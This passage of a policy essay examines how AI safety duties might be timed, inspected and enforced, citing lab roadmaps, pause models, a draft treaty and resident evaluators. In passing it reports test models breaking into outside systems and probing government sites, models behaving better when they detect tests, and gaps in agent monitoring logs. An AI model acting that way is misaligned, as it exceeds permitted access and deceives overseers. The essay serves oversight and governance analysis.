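| Check training and behaviour against Claude's Constitution, which says how its models should behave | 1 October 2026 | Partly done, then retired on 19 October |
| Find ways around its own weapons safeguards better than outside testers do | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October 2026 |

Anthropic met or nearly met most of these dates. Its policy proposals may have been on time, because the document it counts as meeting that goal, the *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), is dated June. But many of the early goals were studies, plans and prototypes, which a company can finish on time and still have weak protection for its models.

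The test of weapons safeguards is better evidence, because Anthropic set its criteria for success beforehand. The test compared an automated system with outsiders who were offered rewards for getting around the safeguards. In 24 comparisons, the system beat the best human submission 23 times and tied once. The system took one or two days, while the outsiders had weeks or months. Anthropic ran the comparison and judged the result itself, so an independent repeat would be useful.

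Ten days before the May deadline for its list of security requirements, Anthropic gave itself a four-and-a-half-month extension so that it could put the resources into a broader security goal. It published the old date, the new date and the reason, as a good regulator would require, but no outsider had to approve the change. Anthropic later said the broader project had focused on prototypes rather than physical security, which had been part of the original plan.

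The goal on Claude's Constitution is harder to judge. Anthropic kept the document up to date and tested models against it, but tested its own safety arguments less extensively than intended. It also stopped routine checks of a sample of its training data because they found nothing that its existing reviews had missed. It retired the goal 18 days after the target date while it reconsidered which alignment goals would be most effective. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) says the company will try not to weaken goals simply because it can't meet them, but outsiders can't check its reasons.

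The dates in the roadmap may also be too late by Anthropic's own forecasts. The company thinks it plausible that its systems could fully automate the work of large research teams in fields such as weapons development and AI as soon as early 2027. It expects to have finished most of its goals by then, but its broadest security goal, a "strong majority" of a list of improvements to protect its models, has a target date of 1 July 2027. If the forecast is right, Anthropic could have such a system for months before the security work is due. Under the old policy, it would have had to wait for adequate safeguards.

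### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 to strengthen safeguards. In August it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, while it strengthened its controls. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal tests. The run resumed on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) reports that the company paused training of its latest models again in September and said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

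OpenAI wants Congress to regulate in a similar way. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) calls on the company's behalf for mandatory national safety rules based on capability.

One way to turn such pauses into a rule is to require a *safety case* before each major training run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Operators in safety-critical industries have long used them. A developer would have to wait until it could make that argument.

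A safety case for training is harder to write than one for deployment, because the model doesn't exist yet. The developer would have to predict the model's abilities from smaller or earlier ones, and show that the training environment would contain it if the prediction was wrong. But waiting until deployment to require a safety case would be too late for incidents such as those at OpenAI, which happened during tests and training. The developer shouldn't be the only judge of its own argument. Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties decide which developers must make such arguments and which arguments are good enough.

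### Fixing the date or fixing the risk

Legislators would like to promise the public both a safe level of risk and a predictable timetable. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) uses a mathematical model to work out when both are possible. In the model, a developer divides its growing computing power between serving customers, research to make its AI systems more capable, and safety research. Safety research reduces the risk from every later system, but the regulator doesn't know by how much.

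Gan compares two approaches. Under a *risk ceiling*, the developer slows down whenever the chance of catastrophe in a month would exceed a set limit. Under the other approach, the regulator fixes the share of computing power that goes to each activity, which also fixes the dates when more capable models arrive. If safety research turns out to be less productive than expected, the ceiling causes a longer delay, while the fixed shares leave more risk.

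The numbers come from judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group assumes that AI, at full speed, would take 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. Gan notes that other forecasters put the risk much lower. The regulator in the example allows at most 12 extra months, so the developer has at most 30 months in total.

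Without safety research, the final model's risk would be about 57 times the ceiling, so it would have to be halved about 5.8 times to meet the ceiling. At the research productivity Gan assumes, a developer that put all its computing power into safety research would need 2.9 months for each halving, or about 17.2 months in total, which is within the 30-month deadline. If research were less than 57% as productive (17.2 divided by 30), no policy could meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

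That calculation leaves no computing power for developing the models, so a workable policy needs more favorable conditions. Gan finds one that works at 69% of the assumed productivity. The developer spends a year entirely on safety research, then follows its original development plan a year late. At that productivity, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service.

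If safety research were only half as productive as assumed, the developer in Gan's simulation would need 25 months of delay to stay under the ceiling, more than twice what the regulator allows. With one set of fixed shares, development would still finish on time, in month 30. But if safety research achieved nothing, that slowdown would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points compared with full speed, because people would be running dangerous models for longer without making them safer.

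Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe, so these figures are not forecasts. A risk ceiling would also need assessors who could estimate that chance each month, and current testing gives little reason to think they could do so accurately. The model is still useful for judging a proposed law. If legislators promise both a fixed date and a fixed level of safety, they are assuming the safety work will succeed by that date.

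### Why a pause gets harder to keep

Under an international agreement, a country that waits may also be overtaken by one that cheats. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two rival countries that agree to pause frontier AI for 36 months. The follower starts six months behind. If it secretly resumed work on the first day, it would catch the paused leader in 12 months, partly because it can learn from what the leader has already done.

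During the pause, both countries keep adding computing power, which Gan assumes doubles every six months. Neither has a more capable model than before, but a country that cheats later can work faster. If the follower starts in month 12, it needs 8.6 months to catch up. If it starts in month 24, it needs 5.7. The leader therefore has less time to discover the cheating and respond, even though the visible gap hasn't changed.

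Gan then asks whether the countries would pay for enough monitoring. Each country values a lasting pause at 2.5 points, a successful secret advance at 3.2, and an open race at 1.0. A country caught in time ends up in an open race. If its chance of being caught in time is *q*, cheating is worth 3.2(1 − *q*) + 1.0*q* on average. Cheating is no better than keeping the agreement when *q* is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

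A country gains 1.5 points more from a pause than from a race, so it won't pay more than that for monitoring. At Gan's assumed price, 1.5 points buys monitoring that would take about 18 months on average to detect a secret programme. Such monitoring needs 6.9 months to reach a 32% chance of detection, which is the chance needed to deter cheating. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.9 months in month 18.9 of the pause. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth to either country.

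Other assumptions give very different dates.

| Assumption | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Both countries verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs a month to restart | 14.8 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower has the leader's computing power and can't learn from it | Never holds |

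Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer and so more valuable to both countries. Gan assumes that it cuts the risk of catastrophe under the agreement from 10% to 6.8%. The 31.8-month figure marks the point where the model stops applying, because the pause would be too close to its scheduled end for the follower to catch up. Monitoring would still deter cheating at that point.

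Gan chose the values of 2.5, 3.2 and 1.0, and the cost of monitoring, to illustrate the argument. No evidence shows how much governments value control over advanced AI. When Gan replaces the risks in the example with those from the 75% scenario, the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a scenario with a 25% risk, it barely lasts beyond the first day. Gan also assumes that passing the paused leader is a decisive advantage, although in the main simulation the leader still reaches the most advanced level first after it restarts.

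None of the dates should go into a treaty, but negotiators should account for the reason behind them, which is that a follower needs less time to catch up as computing power grows. A rule that gives inspectors ten months to detect cheating would be adequate at the start of Gan's pause but too slow by month 12, when the follower could catch up in 8.6 months. An agreement that lets computing power grow should therefore shorten its detection deadlines over time, or end before they become impossible to meet. Negotiators could also limit the growth of computing power so that the catch-up time shrinks more slowly.

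### Combining a date with a capability trigger

Lawmakers can combine the two triggers. In the weight-security example, they could require the safeguards by month 24 or before the developer trains a model above a stated capability threshold, whichever comes first. A developer that expects to cross the threshold in month 10 would have to finish its safeguards by then or postpone the training run. If its tests failed to detect that it had crossed the threshold, the month 24 deadline would still apply.

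The Commission's abandoned plan for the AI Act also had long-stop dates, but its trigger was companies' readiness, so a sudden jump in AI capabilities would not have brought any duty forward.

A capability trigger needs an earlier warning level because safeguards take time to build. Suppose the danger begins at a certain time horizon and the safeguards take 12 months. If horizons double every four months, they will double three times during the work, so the warning should come at one-eighth of the dangerous level. If they double every seven months, it could come at about three-tenths of that level. Regulators don't know which rate will apply, so they should probably choose the lower level, although some developers would then pay for safeguards earlier than necessary. A real threshold should also use tests of dangerous abilities.

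As a backup, lawmakers could presume that any model trained with more than a certain amount of compute has the dangerous ability unless the developer shows otherwise. This would give developers a reason to test properly, because a weak test wouldn't release them from the duty. Models trained with less compute would still need capability tests.

Similar combinations could be used to decide when to *relax* limits on AI. Finke found that none of the arms-control and environmental treaties in a survey set conditions for ending the whole treaty. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but developers may spend the time preparing to expand as soon as it passes, and lobbyists know when to apply pressure. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the safety conditions for easing the limits. Countries could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.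 The fixed period would give experts time to work out sensible conditions, but governments would have to join before knowing what they were.

Many duties don't need a capability trigger. A developer can list who has access to its weights, report incidents and protect whistleblowers however capable its models are, so a fixed date for these duties is simpler and harder to dispute. A capability trigger makes the most sense for expensive safeguards that matter only once a model can do serious harm. If those safeguards aren't ready when a developer wants to cross the capability threshold, it should delay the training run, even if the calendar deadline is a year away.

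## How can inspectors check AI hazards that are mobile and hidden?

A capability trigger is only useful if someone outside the developer can tell when a model reaches it. Inspectors can check chips, data centres and a developer's working practices reasonably well. They are much worse at finding copies of a model or judging what it can do, and they can't learn about undeclared sites by visiting declared ones.

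### Copies that nobody can count

A large AI model can fit on a portable drive. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), modern models have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights. At one byte each, a trillion weights take up one terabyte. A thief who copies the file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice.

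Developers also publish weights deliberately. By mid-2025 they had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and the weights of many of these models were free to download. A government can order a company to take the weights off its website, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

Models can also cause harm far from where they run. Charnock and colleagues report that in 2026, models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were testing got into other organisations' computer systems. Inspectors therefore can't assume that a test's effects stay in the building where it began.

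A developer can't prove that it has deleted every copy of an AI model, so no inspector can certify that the deletion is complete. A regulator that grants an extension therefore can't verify that the danger is gone when the extension ends.

Like AI models, landmines can be hidden, but they mostly stay where soldiers laid them. Floods move some and armed groups lay new ones, but when a survey team finds a minefield, the mines are usually still there for deminers to remove a year later. Each removal also reduces the number of mines left, whereas deleting one copy of a model leaves the others intact.

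### Models that outsiders never see

Most outside evaluations happen because a company plans to release a model. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model meant only for internal use may never get one. A company could also train a model without declaring it, and even the developer may miss a problem in a model that behaves better when it detects a test.

Governments therefore can't count on a developer's report to contain a complete inventory. According to a METR assessment that Charnock and colleagues cite, developers differ in how thoroughly they track their own use of computing power, so even an honest developer may leave something out.

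Hidden copies are a problem for the milestone in the weight-security example, where each developer must list every copy of its weights by month 12. An inspector can check that each listed copy exists and that its protections work, but can't use the list to find copies the developer left out. The regulator should also require the developer to explain how it searched, including which servers, backups and transfer records it examined, so that an inspector could repeat part of the search.

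### Why the file itself reveals so little

Inspectors cannot identify a hazard by reading a model's weights the way a chemist can identify sarin by testing a sample from a shell. The weights are only numbers, and Scher and colleagues note that nobody can say with certainty how a model will act in situations unlike its training.

Inspectors therefore have to test the model. A test shows only what the testers managed to get the model to do, so a model that fails may still have the ability they were testing for.

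Unlike stored nerve agent, the same file can also become more dangerous after the inspection. Someone may discover a new way of prompting an old model that makes it much better at a critical task.

This leaves regulators without a fixed total on which to base percentage milestones like those in the chemical weapons treaty. They can instead set milestones for work completed, such as the number of data centres a developer has secured, but an official considering an extension still won't know how much danger remains.

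### Syria's declared and undeclared weapons

Syria is the closest precedent for a party that declares part of a dangerous stockpile and hides the rest. In August 2013, a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Under pressure from Russia and the United States, and to avoid airstrikes, Syria then joined the chemical weapons treaty and agreed to give up its stockpile (Arab News, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026).

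The treaty's original members had ten years to destroy their weapons, but Syria got about nine months. It had to destroy its production equipment by 1 November 2013, send its most dangerous chemicals abroad by 31 December, and ship most of the rest by 5 February 2014. It met the November deadline but missed both removal deadlines, with the first shipment leaving in January 2014 and the last in June. Syria blamed the delays on its civil war, which did make the roads dangerous, but some governments suspected the Syrians of stalling.

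Other countries then destroyed most of the roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals that Syria had declared, some of it aboard an American ship. The OPCW announced in January 2016 that the last of these chemicals had been destroyed. The work finished late but took far less time than the Russian and American programmes. Short deadlines worked fairly well for a stock that inspectors could see.

But Syria's declaration was incomplete. According to Al-Bab (2025), a blog about the Middle East, OPCW investigators concluded that Syria's air force had carried out two sarin attacks on the town of Ltamenah in 2017, so the government must have kept some sarin or made more. The treaty's members gave Syria 90 days to declare what it had left. When it did not, they suspended its voting rights and barred it from holding office in the OPCW.

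That penalty didn't uncover the missing weapons. Of the 26 issues inspectors had raised about the 2013 declaration, 19 were still unresolved in June 2025, according to Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria’s chemical weapons stockpile* (2025). A 2013 Security Council resolution also led to monthly reports on Syria (OPCW, 2026), but after more than a decade of these reports, governments still hadn't learned where the undeclared weapons were.

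Inspectors made major progress after the Assad government fell in December 2024 and the new authorities agreed to cooperate. Between March 2025 and early January 2026, they visited 19 places, only four of which Syria had declared. They also interviewed former weapons experts and collected more than 6,000 documents, according to Global Issues' *Syria signals renewed cooperation on chemical weapons destruction* (2026). In May 2026, more than 12 years after Syria's original declaration, the OPCW reported dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, according to AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

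AI inspectors would have some advantages over the inspectors in Syria, who were obstructed for years by a government they couldn't overrule. A national regulator that suspects a company can ask a court for a search warrant, and many employees could safely talk to the regulator. But Syria's bombs could still be found after 12 years, while a developer can delete or move a hidden model in an afternoon and leave far less evidence.

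### What random inspections find

Suppose companies have declared 100 data centres, two of which are breaking the rules, and inspectors have time to visit 20 at random. The chance that they miss one particular offender is 80/100, because 80 sites go uninspected. If they miss it, 79 of the other 99 sites are also uninspected, so the chance that they miss the other offender as well is 79/99. The chance of missing both is:

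(80/100) × (79/99) ≈ 0.64

Inspectors therefore have about a 36% chance of finding at least one breach. The table shows how that changes in other situations.

| Situation | Chance of finding at least one breach |
|---|---|
| 20 random visits, both breaches at declared sites | 36% |
| The same, but inspectors recognise a breach only half the time | 19% |
| 20 random visits, one of the breaches at an undeclared site | 20% |
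| 20 random visits, both breaches at undeclared sites | 0% |
| 69 random visits, both breaches at declared sites | 91% |
| 20 random visits within a group of 40 sites known to include both breaches | 76% |

Inspectors would need to make more than three times as many visits to raise the chance of finding at least one of the two breaches from 36% to about 90%. A tip from an employee or an odd electricity bill can help more than dozens of extra visits, because it narrows the search. Inspectors could also draw a new random sample every quarter. If both breaches stayed where they were, four rounds would have about an 83% chance of finding at least one, but a company could make detection much less likely by moving the forbidden work between visits.

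In Gan's example of two countries that pause frontier AI, a 32% chance of detection in time was enough to deter cheating. Random visits would exceed 32% here if inspectors always recognised a breach and found it soon enough. But a government that planned to cheat is unlikely to do so at a declared site, so inspectors also need ways to find undeclared ones.

### Chips, buildings and electricity

Training a frontier model takes a lot of specialised equipment, which is much harder to hide than the finished model. Scher and colleagues report that Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and that only ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggests that a register of the best AI chips could start with reports from just six companies. The register would track each chip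 from the factory to its destruction, and the last recorded holder would be responsible if a chip went missing.

Auditors can check roughly where a chip is without visiting it. They send it a coded question that only that chip can answer and time the reply. A signal travels at most 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within one millisecond can't be more than 150 kilometres away. A slow answer proves less, because the network may have caused the delay.

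Large data centres are also conspicuous. Belfield expects that the biggest training run of 2030 could need 5 gigawatts, about as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce. According to Scher and colleagues, a site with more than 100,000 H100s (Nvidia AI chips) is hard to hide, and intelligence services could probably find one with around 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect that finding a site with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult.

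Once inspectors have found a data centre, they can check what it is doing by comparing its power use and network traffic with the work the operator has declared, and by rerunning a sample of that work to see whether they get the same result. They can also limit what the chips can do. With the methods of 2025, training needed much faster connections between chips than running a finished model did, so slow cables would largely prevent training but still allow finished models to run. Scher and colleagues don't think remote checks are secure enough yet, so they want inspectors on site, or the chips switched off, until better technology is ready.

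These checks are more useful against secret training than against stolen weights, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. The one-terabyte model described earlier would fit on sixteen H100s, which have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. A thief could run it on about $500,000 worth of chips (at 2025 prices), though only for a limited number of users.

### A draft treaty with 120 days to declare chips

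Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that thinks AI far smarter than people could cause human extinction. Their draft treaty would prevent anyone from building such AI until it can be built safely, which they think could take decades. The United States and China would lead the treaty's coalition, and each could veto its decisions.

| Activity | Limit in the draft | What the draft requires |
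|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | More than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Smaller training runs | More than 10²² FLOP | Advance report, and written approval from US and Chinese inspectors |
| Owning a group of connected chips | More than 16 H100s or the equivalent | Move to a declared site within 120 days |
| Registering those groups | Same | First register within 120 days, then updates at least every 90 days |
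| Moving AI chips | Any planned transfer | At least 14 days' notice, and approval |

The ban would start at a tenth of the computing power at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk as of 2026, and a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They set the computing threshold low to leave a margin for better algorithms.

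The limit of 16 chips comes from a calculation of training time. At a realistic but optimistic speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A small group of undeclared chips could therefore do some training, but would be a slow way to break the ban. Larger groups of hidden chips would be much faster if they worked together equally well.

| Hidden H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Could inspectors find them? |
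|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | Within the legal limit |
| 100 | 117 days | Quite difficult below this size |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | About 1 day | Probably |

A country with 100 hidden chips could finish a banned training run before the first register was due. The risk is smaller than this suggests, because the draft sets its threshold well below the scale of the largest models. Even 1,000 chips would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold at which the American state laws begin to apply.

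Better algorithms would make small hidden sites more dangerous. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. After two years, a model that once took 10²⁴ FLOP would take about a ninth as much, and 16 chips could train it in 81 days instead of two years. Inspectors would have to keep lowering the limit until it covered ordinary home computers. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods, which is probably its most controversial part. Inspectors would have to enforce this restriction through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers. The task is more manageable because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

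There are other reasons to doubt that the draft would work:

- The 120 days may be too short. Governments could find the biggest data centres within weeks, but they may have to build new space before they can move thousands of scattered chips into monitored sites. The article on declaring chips offers no extra time for this.
- Military and intelligence sites could get lighter inspections to protect their secrets. This would make governments more willing to join, but these are also places where a government might hide a forbidden project.
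- The draft mostly controls training. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 didn't obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running. Developers have since come to rely more on their models for AI research, so inspectors may also have to check what existing models are doing, which is harder.

The biggest obstacle is political. Scher and colleagues accept that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to sign such a treaty. They also acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead in AI and might expose secrets to foreign inspectors. They think the risk of extinction justifies these drawbacks, so a government that thinks the risk is small has little reason to agree.

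They also consider staging the declarations. Sites with more than 100,000 chips might have ten days to declare, and those with more than 10,000 a further 30. Inspectors could start with the sites that are easiest to find while they build up their capacity. But owners of smaller sites, which are already the hardest to find, would have more time to hide their chips. Freezing chip movements from the first day would reduce this problem, though inspectors would struggle to enforce the freeze at sites they hadn't yet located.

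### Leaving inspections until last

Belfield proposes a slower route, in which governments accept intrusive inspections only after years of working together. National rules would come first. Developers would notify their government before a large training run, and later might have to show that the run was acceptably safe or get permission for it. Data centres would send auditors anonymous reports on how their chips were being used, with physical inspections possible later. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would then develop in five phases:

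1. National AI safety institutes test new frontier models.
2. The institutes share information and work out common methods.
3. Governments agree on safeguards at international AI summits.
4. The agency checks whether companies keep to the safeguards, starting with the documents they publish and later using remote monitoring.
5. Inspectors try out visits to data centres.

History supports Belfield's position. Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms-control agreements during the Cold War. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared exposing their trade secrets. Belfield would limit AI inspections to the largest data centres, where inspectors might examine only randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering.

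The drawback of this approach is delay. The IAEA agreed on its model rules for inspections only in the early 1970s, about thirteen years after its founding. Belfield's phases have an order but few dates, so governments could stay at the document-sharing stage for a long time without missing a deadline. Meanwhile, the models would improve, and a country that broke an agreement might need less and less time to catch up with its rivals.

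Critics of an "IAEA for AI" have argued that countries don't agree on the danger, and that software is too intangible to inspect like uranium. Belfield replies that independent tests will produce evidence about the danger, and that training needs huge amounts of equipment and electricity. The point about equipment and electricity is convincing for training, but the weights it produces are as intangible as the critics say. Belfield also accepts that the proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved a lot or developers learned to spread training across many small sites.

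The two proposals also depend on different countries. Belfield thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies, because of rivalry with China, Chinese anger over export controls and fears of spying. The agency could then use access to the best chips as a reward for accepting inspections. MIRI's draft needs China to take part from the start. An agency of allies would be easier to create, but it couldn't assure its members that China wasn't secretly training a more powerful model.

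### Evaluators inside the company

A chip inspector can see that a data centre is busy, but not whether the developer would notice if one of its models misbehaved. To find that out, someone has to see the company's systems, talk to its staff and read its records. Charnock and colleagues recommend that frontier developers let independent evaluators do this, usually in the company's own offices. They divide the design of this access into seven questions.

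| Question | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | At least how the company monitors its internal AI agents, what those agents can reach, and whether its models behave as intended |
| How do they gather information? | From systems, staff and documents, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
| How long do they stay? | Continuously |
| When do they look more closely? | After serious incidents or major changes |
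| What terms apply? | Access, confidentiality, independence and legal protection, all agreed beforehand |
| What do they publish? | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears about serious problems? | A senior safety employee, then the board or a similar body, and eventually a government |

Other industries already have government inspectors on site. American nuclear power plants each have at least two resident inspectors, and federal supervisors are continuously present at the largest banks. These officials have legal powers, whereas AI evaluators have so far needed the companies' permission. In 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to host evaluators, and Anthropic committed to "ongoing access", but these promises are easier to withdraw than a legal requirement.

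The first two trials were useful but small. A METR evaluator who spent three weeks at Anthropic found a bug that left some of the company's agent activity unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours. Some of the weaknesses would have been very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's systems. This is good evidence for giving evaluators inside access, though one person examined only part of one company's monitoring.

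METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's offices. They planned to stay two days but needed six. They had about 1,300 records of the agents' work and 1.2 million message-board entries to examine, and used around $400,000 worth of AI assistance, which was often unreliable. They couldn't question the model involved, and they estimated that about a tenth of the agents' activity was missing from the records. Some records didn't match what the agents had done. Inspectors who rely on a company's logs therefore need to check that the logs are complete and accurate.

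Developers reasonably object that evaluators may overhear trade secrets, take up engineers' time or uncover something that leads to a lawsuit. In one American case, a court made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A company that volunteers for scrutiny may therefore face legal risks that a more secretive rival avoids, which is a good argument for requiring all developers to accept scrutiny. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving evaluators company laptops, limiting what they can take away, and making them wait before joining a competitor.

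Evaluators' independence is harder to protect, because few organisations can do this work and those that want another invitation may soften their criticism. Evaluators who share an office with company staff for months may also come to see problems as the staff do. Companies could rotate evaluators, but new ones would take time to learn the systems. Their colleagues who don't work at the company could review the findings.

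Control over publication matters as much. OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information from the report on the Hugging Face attack, except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. Charnock and colleagues would let a company remove sensitive details but not findings that merely make it look bad. The evaluators would have to say whether the removed material affected their conclusions.

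Evaluators can also hear from employees who would never write to a regulator. Staff may know that colleagues skip a written procedure, or that a safety system works only on some projects. Some will say less when an evaluator is in the room, so private interviews and whistleblower protection are still necessary. In Syria, former weapons experts began to help inspectors only after the government that employed them had fallen.

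Permanent evaluators would make it harder for a company to hide a model it uses internally, but they wouldn't find a stolen copy or a secret project at a company that refuses to host them.

### Inspecting the weight-security rule

In the weight-security example, inspectors can't certify that no stolen copies exist, but they can test how hard it would be to steal one now. They could check the list of people with access to the weights against the records of who had used them. They could also store a harmless file beside the weights and ask an outside team to try to steal it.

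Security levels could serve as the milestones. The research organisation RAND has defined five, from basic protection to defences against the most capable states. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no AI company met the third level, which should probably stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees. A law could require the second level by month 12 and the third by month 24, and a regulator could refuse an extension to a developer that hadn't reached the second. These levels describe a company's defences rather than the danger of its models, so a developer with a more capable model should have to reach a higher level.

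Any certificate should also expire, perhaps after six months, and a developer that moves its weights to a new data centre should need another inspection sooner.

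## What happens when a deadline is missed?

Suppose inspectors find at month 24 that a developer still hasn't secured its model weights. The regulator can help the company finish or punish it for being late. Which works better depends on why companies miss deadlines, and scholars have debated the same question about states and treaties since the 1990s.

### The case for help

Chayes and Chayes think punishment is usually the wrong response, because few states break a treaty on purpose. They blame breaches on a lack of capacity, the slow pace of economic change and unclear rules. For example, the 1972 treaty on anti-missile defences let the United States and the Soviet Union build early-warning radars only along the edge of their territory. The Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, which was arguably still the edge, and the United States did not react.

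The Soviet Union then built another radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border, and most observers considered this a deliberate breach. After years of argument between the two governments, the Soviet Union admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. The treaty stayed in force throughout, which Chayes and Chayes see as evidence that a treaty can survive a serious violation. But the United States had also linked the dispute to progress on new agreements, so pressure may have mattered as much as talking.

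Four years after governments signed the ozone treaty, only about half of its members had fully reported their use of CFCs. A group of experts found that most of the others were developing countries that couldn't collect the figures without technical help. Threats would have done little where a ministry had no one to collect the data. Nearly all members now report.

Chayes and Chayes also argue that a treaty needs only an acceptable level of compliance. For example, American drivers average perhaps ten miles an hour over the limit on interstate highways, and the police mostly tolerate it. An acceptable level of compliance is a poor standard for guarding model weights, because a single theft from one careless developer could put a dangerous model in criminal hands.

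### The case for punishment

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) reply in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that compliance looks good mainly because most treaties ask for little. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She concludes that rehearsals are useless because her orchestras make no more mistakes at concerts than those in a district that made no cuts, but her orchestras may have switched to easier music. Governments likewise choose which treaties to sign and tend to avoid ones they expect to break.

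"Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" calls a treaty *deep* if it makes states behave very differently from how they would without it. The deeper the treaty, the more a state can gain by cheating, so the threatened punishment must grow too. In the paper's model of two countries with 100% tariffs, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% holds if each country threatens to retaliate for two periods. Even a threat to retaliate forever supports a cut of only about 37%. These figures depend on the model's payoffs, but the principle is more general. The offender must lose at least as much from the punishment as it gained by cheating.

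Downs and colleagues even doubt that the ozone treaty was a hard test, because most of the early cuts in CFC emissions came before governments ratified it. This objection is weaker for the complete phase-out that followed, which required much more.

### What evidence would settle the argument?

Downs and colleagues found few examples of states that made large, costly changes under treaties with little enforcement. If Chayes and Chayes are right, there should be many. Downs and colleagues also observe that when governments tightened the rules on trade and European integration, they strengthened the penalties too. This fits the Downs theory, although governments may have had other reasons.

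A better test would keep the duty the same and change only the punishment. The rules on oil pollution from tankers come fairly close. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and tankers often discharged many times the limit. Governments then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, so that it wouldn't mix with oil. The tanks were expensive and left less room for cargo, yet almost all owners complied.

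Port officials could detain a ship without the right certificate, and detention cost the owner about $20,000 a day, far more than a typical fine. Officials could also see whether a ship had the tanks, whereas they could rarely catch it discharging oil at night. The new rule made breaches easier to detect as well as more expensive, so the case doesn't show how much the punishment achieved by itself.

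AI regulators could collect better evidence by recording why each developer is late and what makes it finish. If late developers catch up soon after receiving money or clearer guidance, that would favor Chayes and Chayes's explanation over that of Downs and colleagues, and the opposite would be true if they catch up only when a penalty is close.

### Which theory fits a rich developer?

A company that can afford billions of dollars of chips can usually afford security staff, so lack of capacity is a weak excuse for missing a deadline. The company may also gain a lot by spending the money on its next model instead. For expensive duties, the argument for enforcement made by Downs and colleagues is therefore the better starting point. They also warn that high compliance may only show that the rules were easy to meet. That warning applies to safety frameworks too, since developers largely write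 their own.

Chayes and Chayes do have a point about unclear rules. The first big dispute under the EU AI Act is over which models it covers. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models on the market. That would exclude the OpenAI and Anthropic models that attacked other organisations during tests. A Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market.

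Guidance could resolve much of this uncertainty in future cases. It would be harsh to fine a company heavily for misreading a rule that officials had never explained, but that excuse should be accepted only once. A company with a large legal department can also ask the regulator what a rule means before acting.

Chayes and Chayes expect states to comply with treaties partly because states negotiate them and needn't sign ones that conflict with their interests. This argument doesn't apply to companies, because a developer can lobby against a law but is still bound by it unless it leaves the market.

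### How large are the penalties?

OpenAI's finance chief said the company's annualised revenue was more than $20 billion in 2025. That figure is unaudited, and annualised revenue can exceed what a fast-growing company earned in the year. It is still useful for comparing the maximum penalties for a developer of roughly that size.

| Law | Maximum penalty | With revenue of $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
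| EU: duties for general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher | $600 million |
| EU: banned uses | €35 million or 7%, whichever is higher | $1.4 billion |
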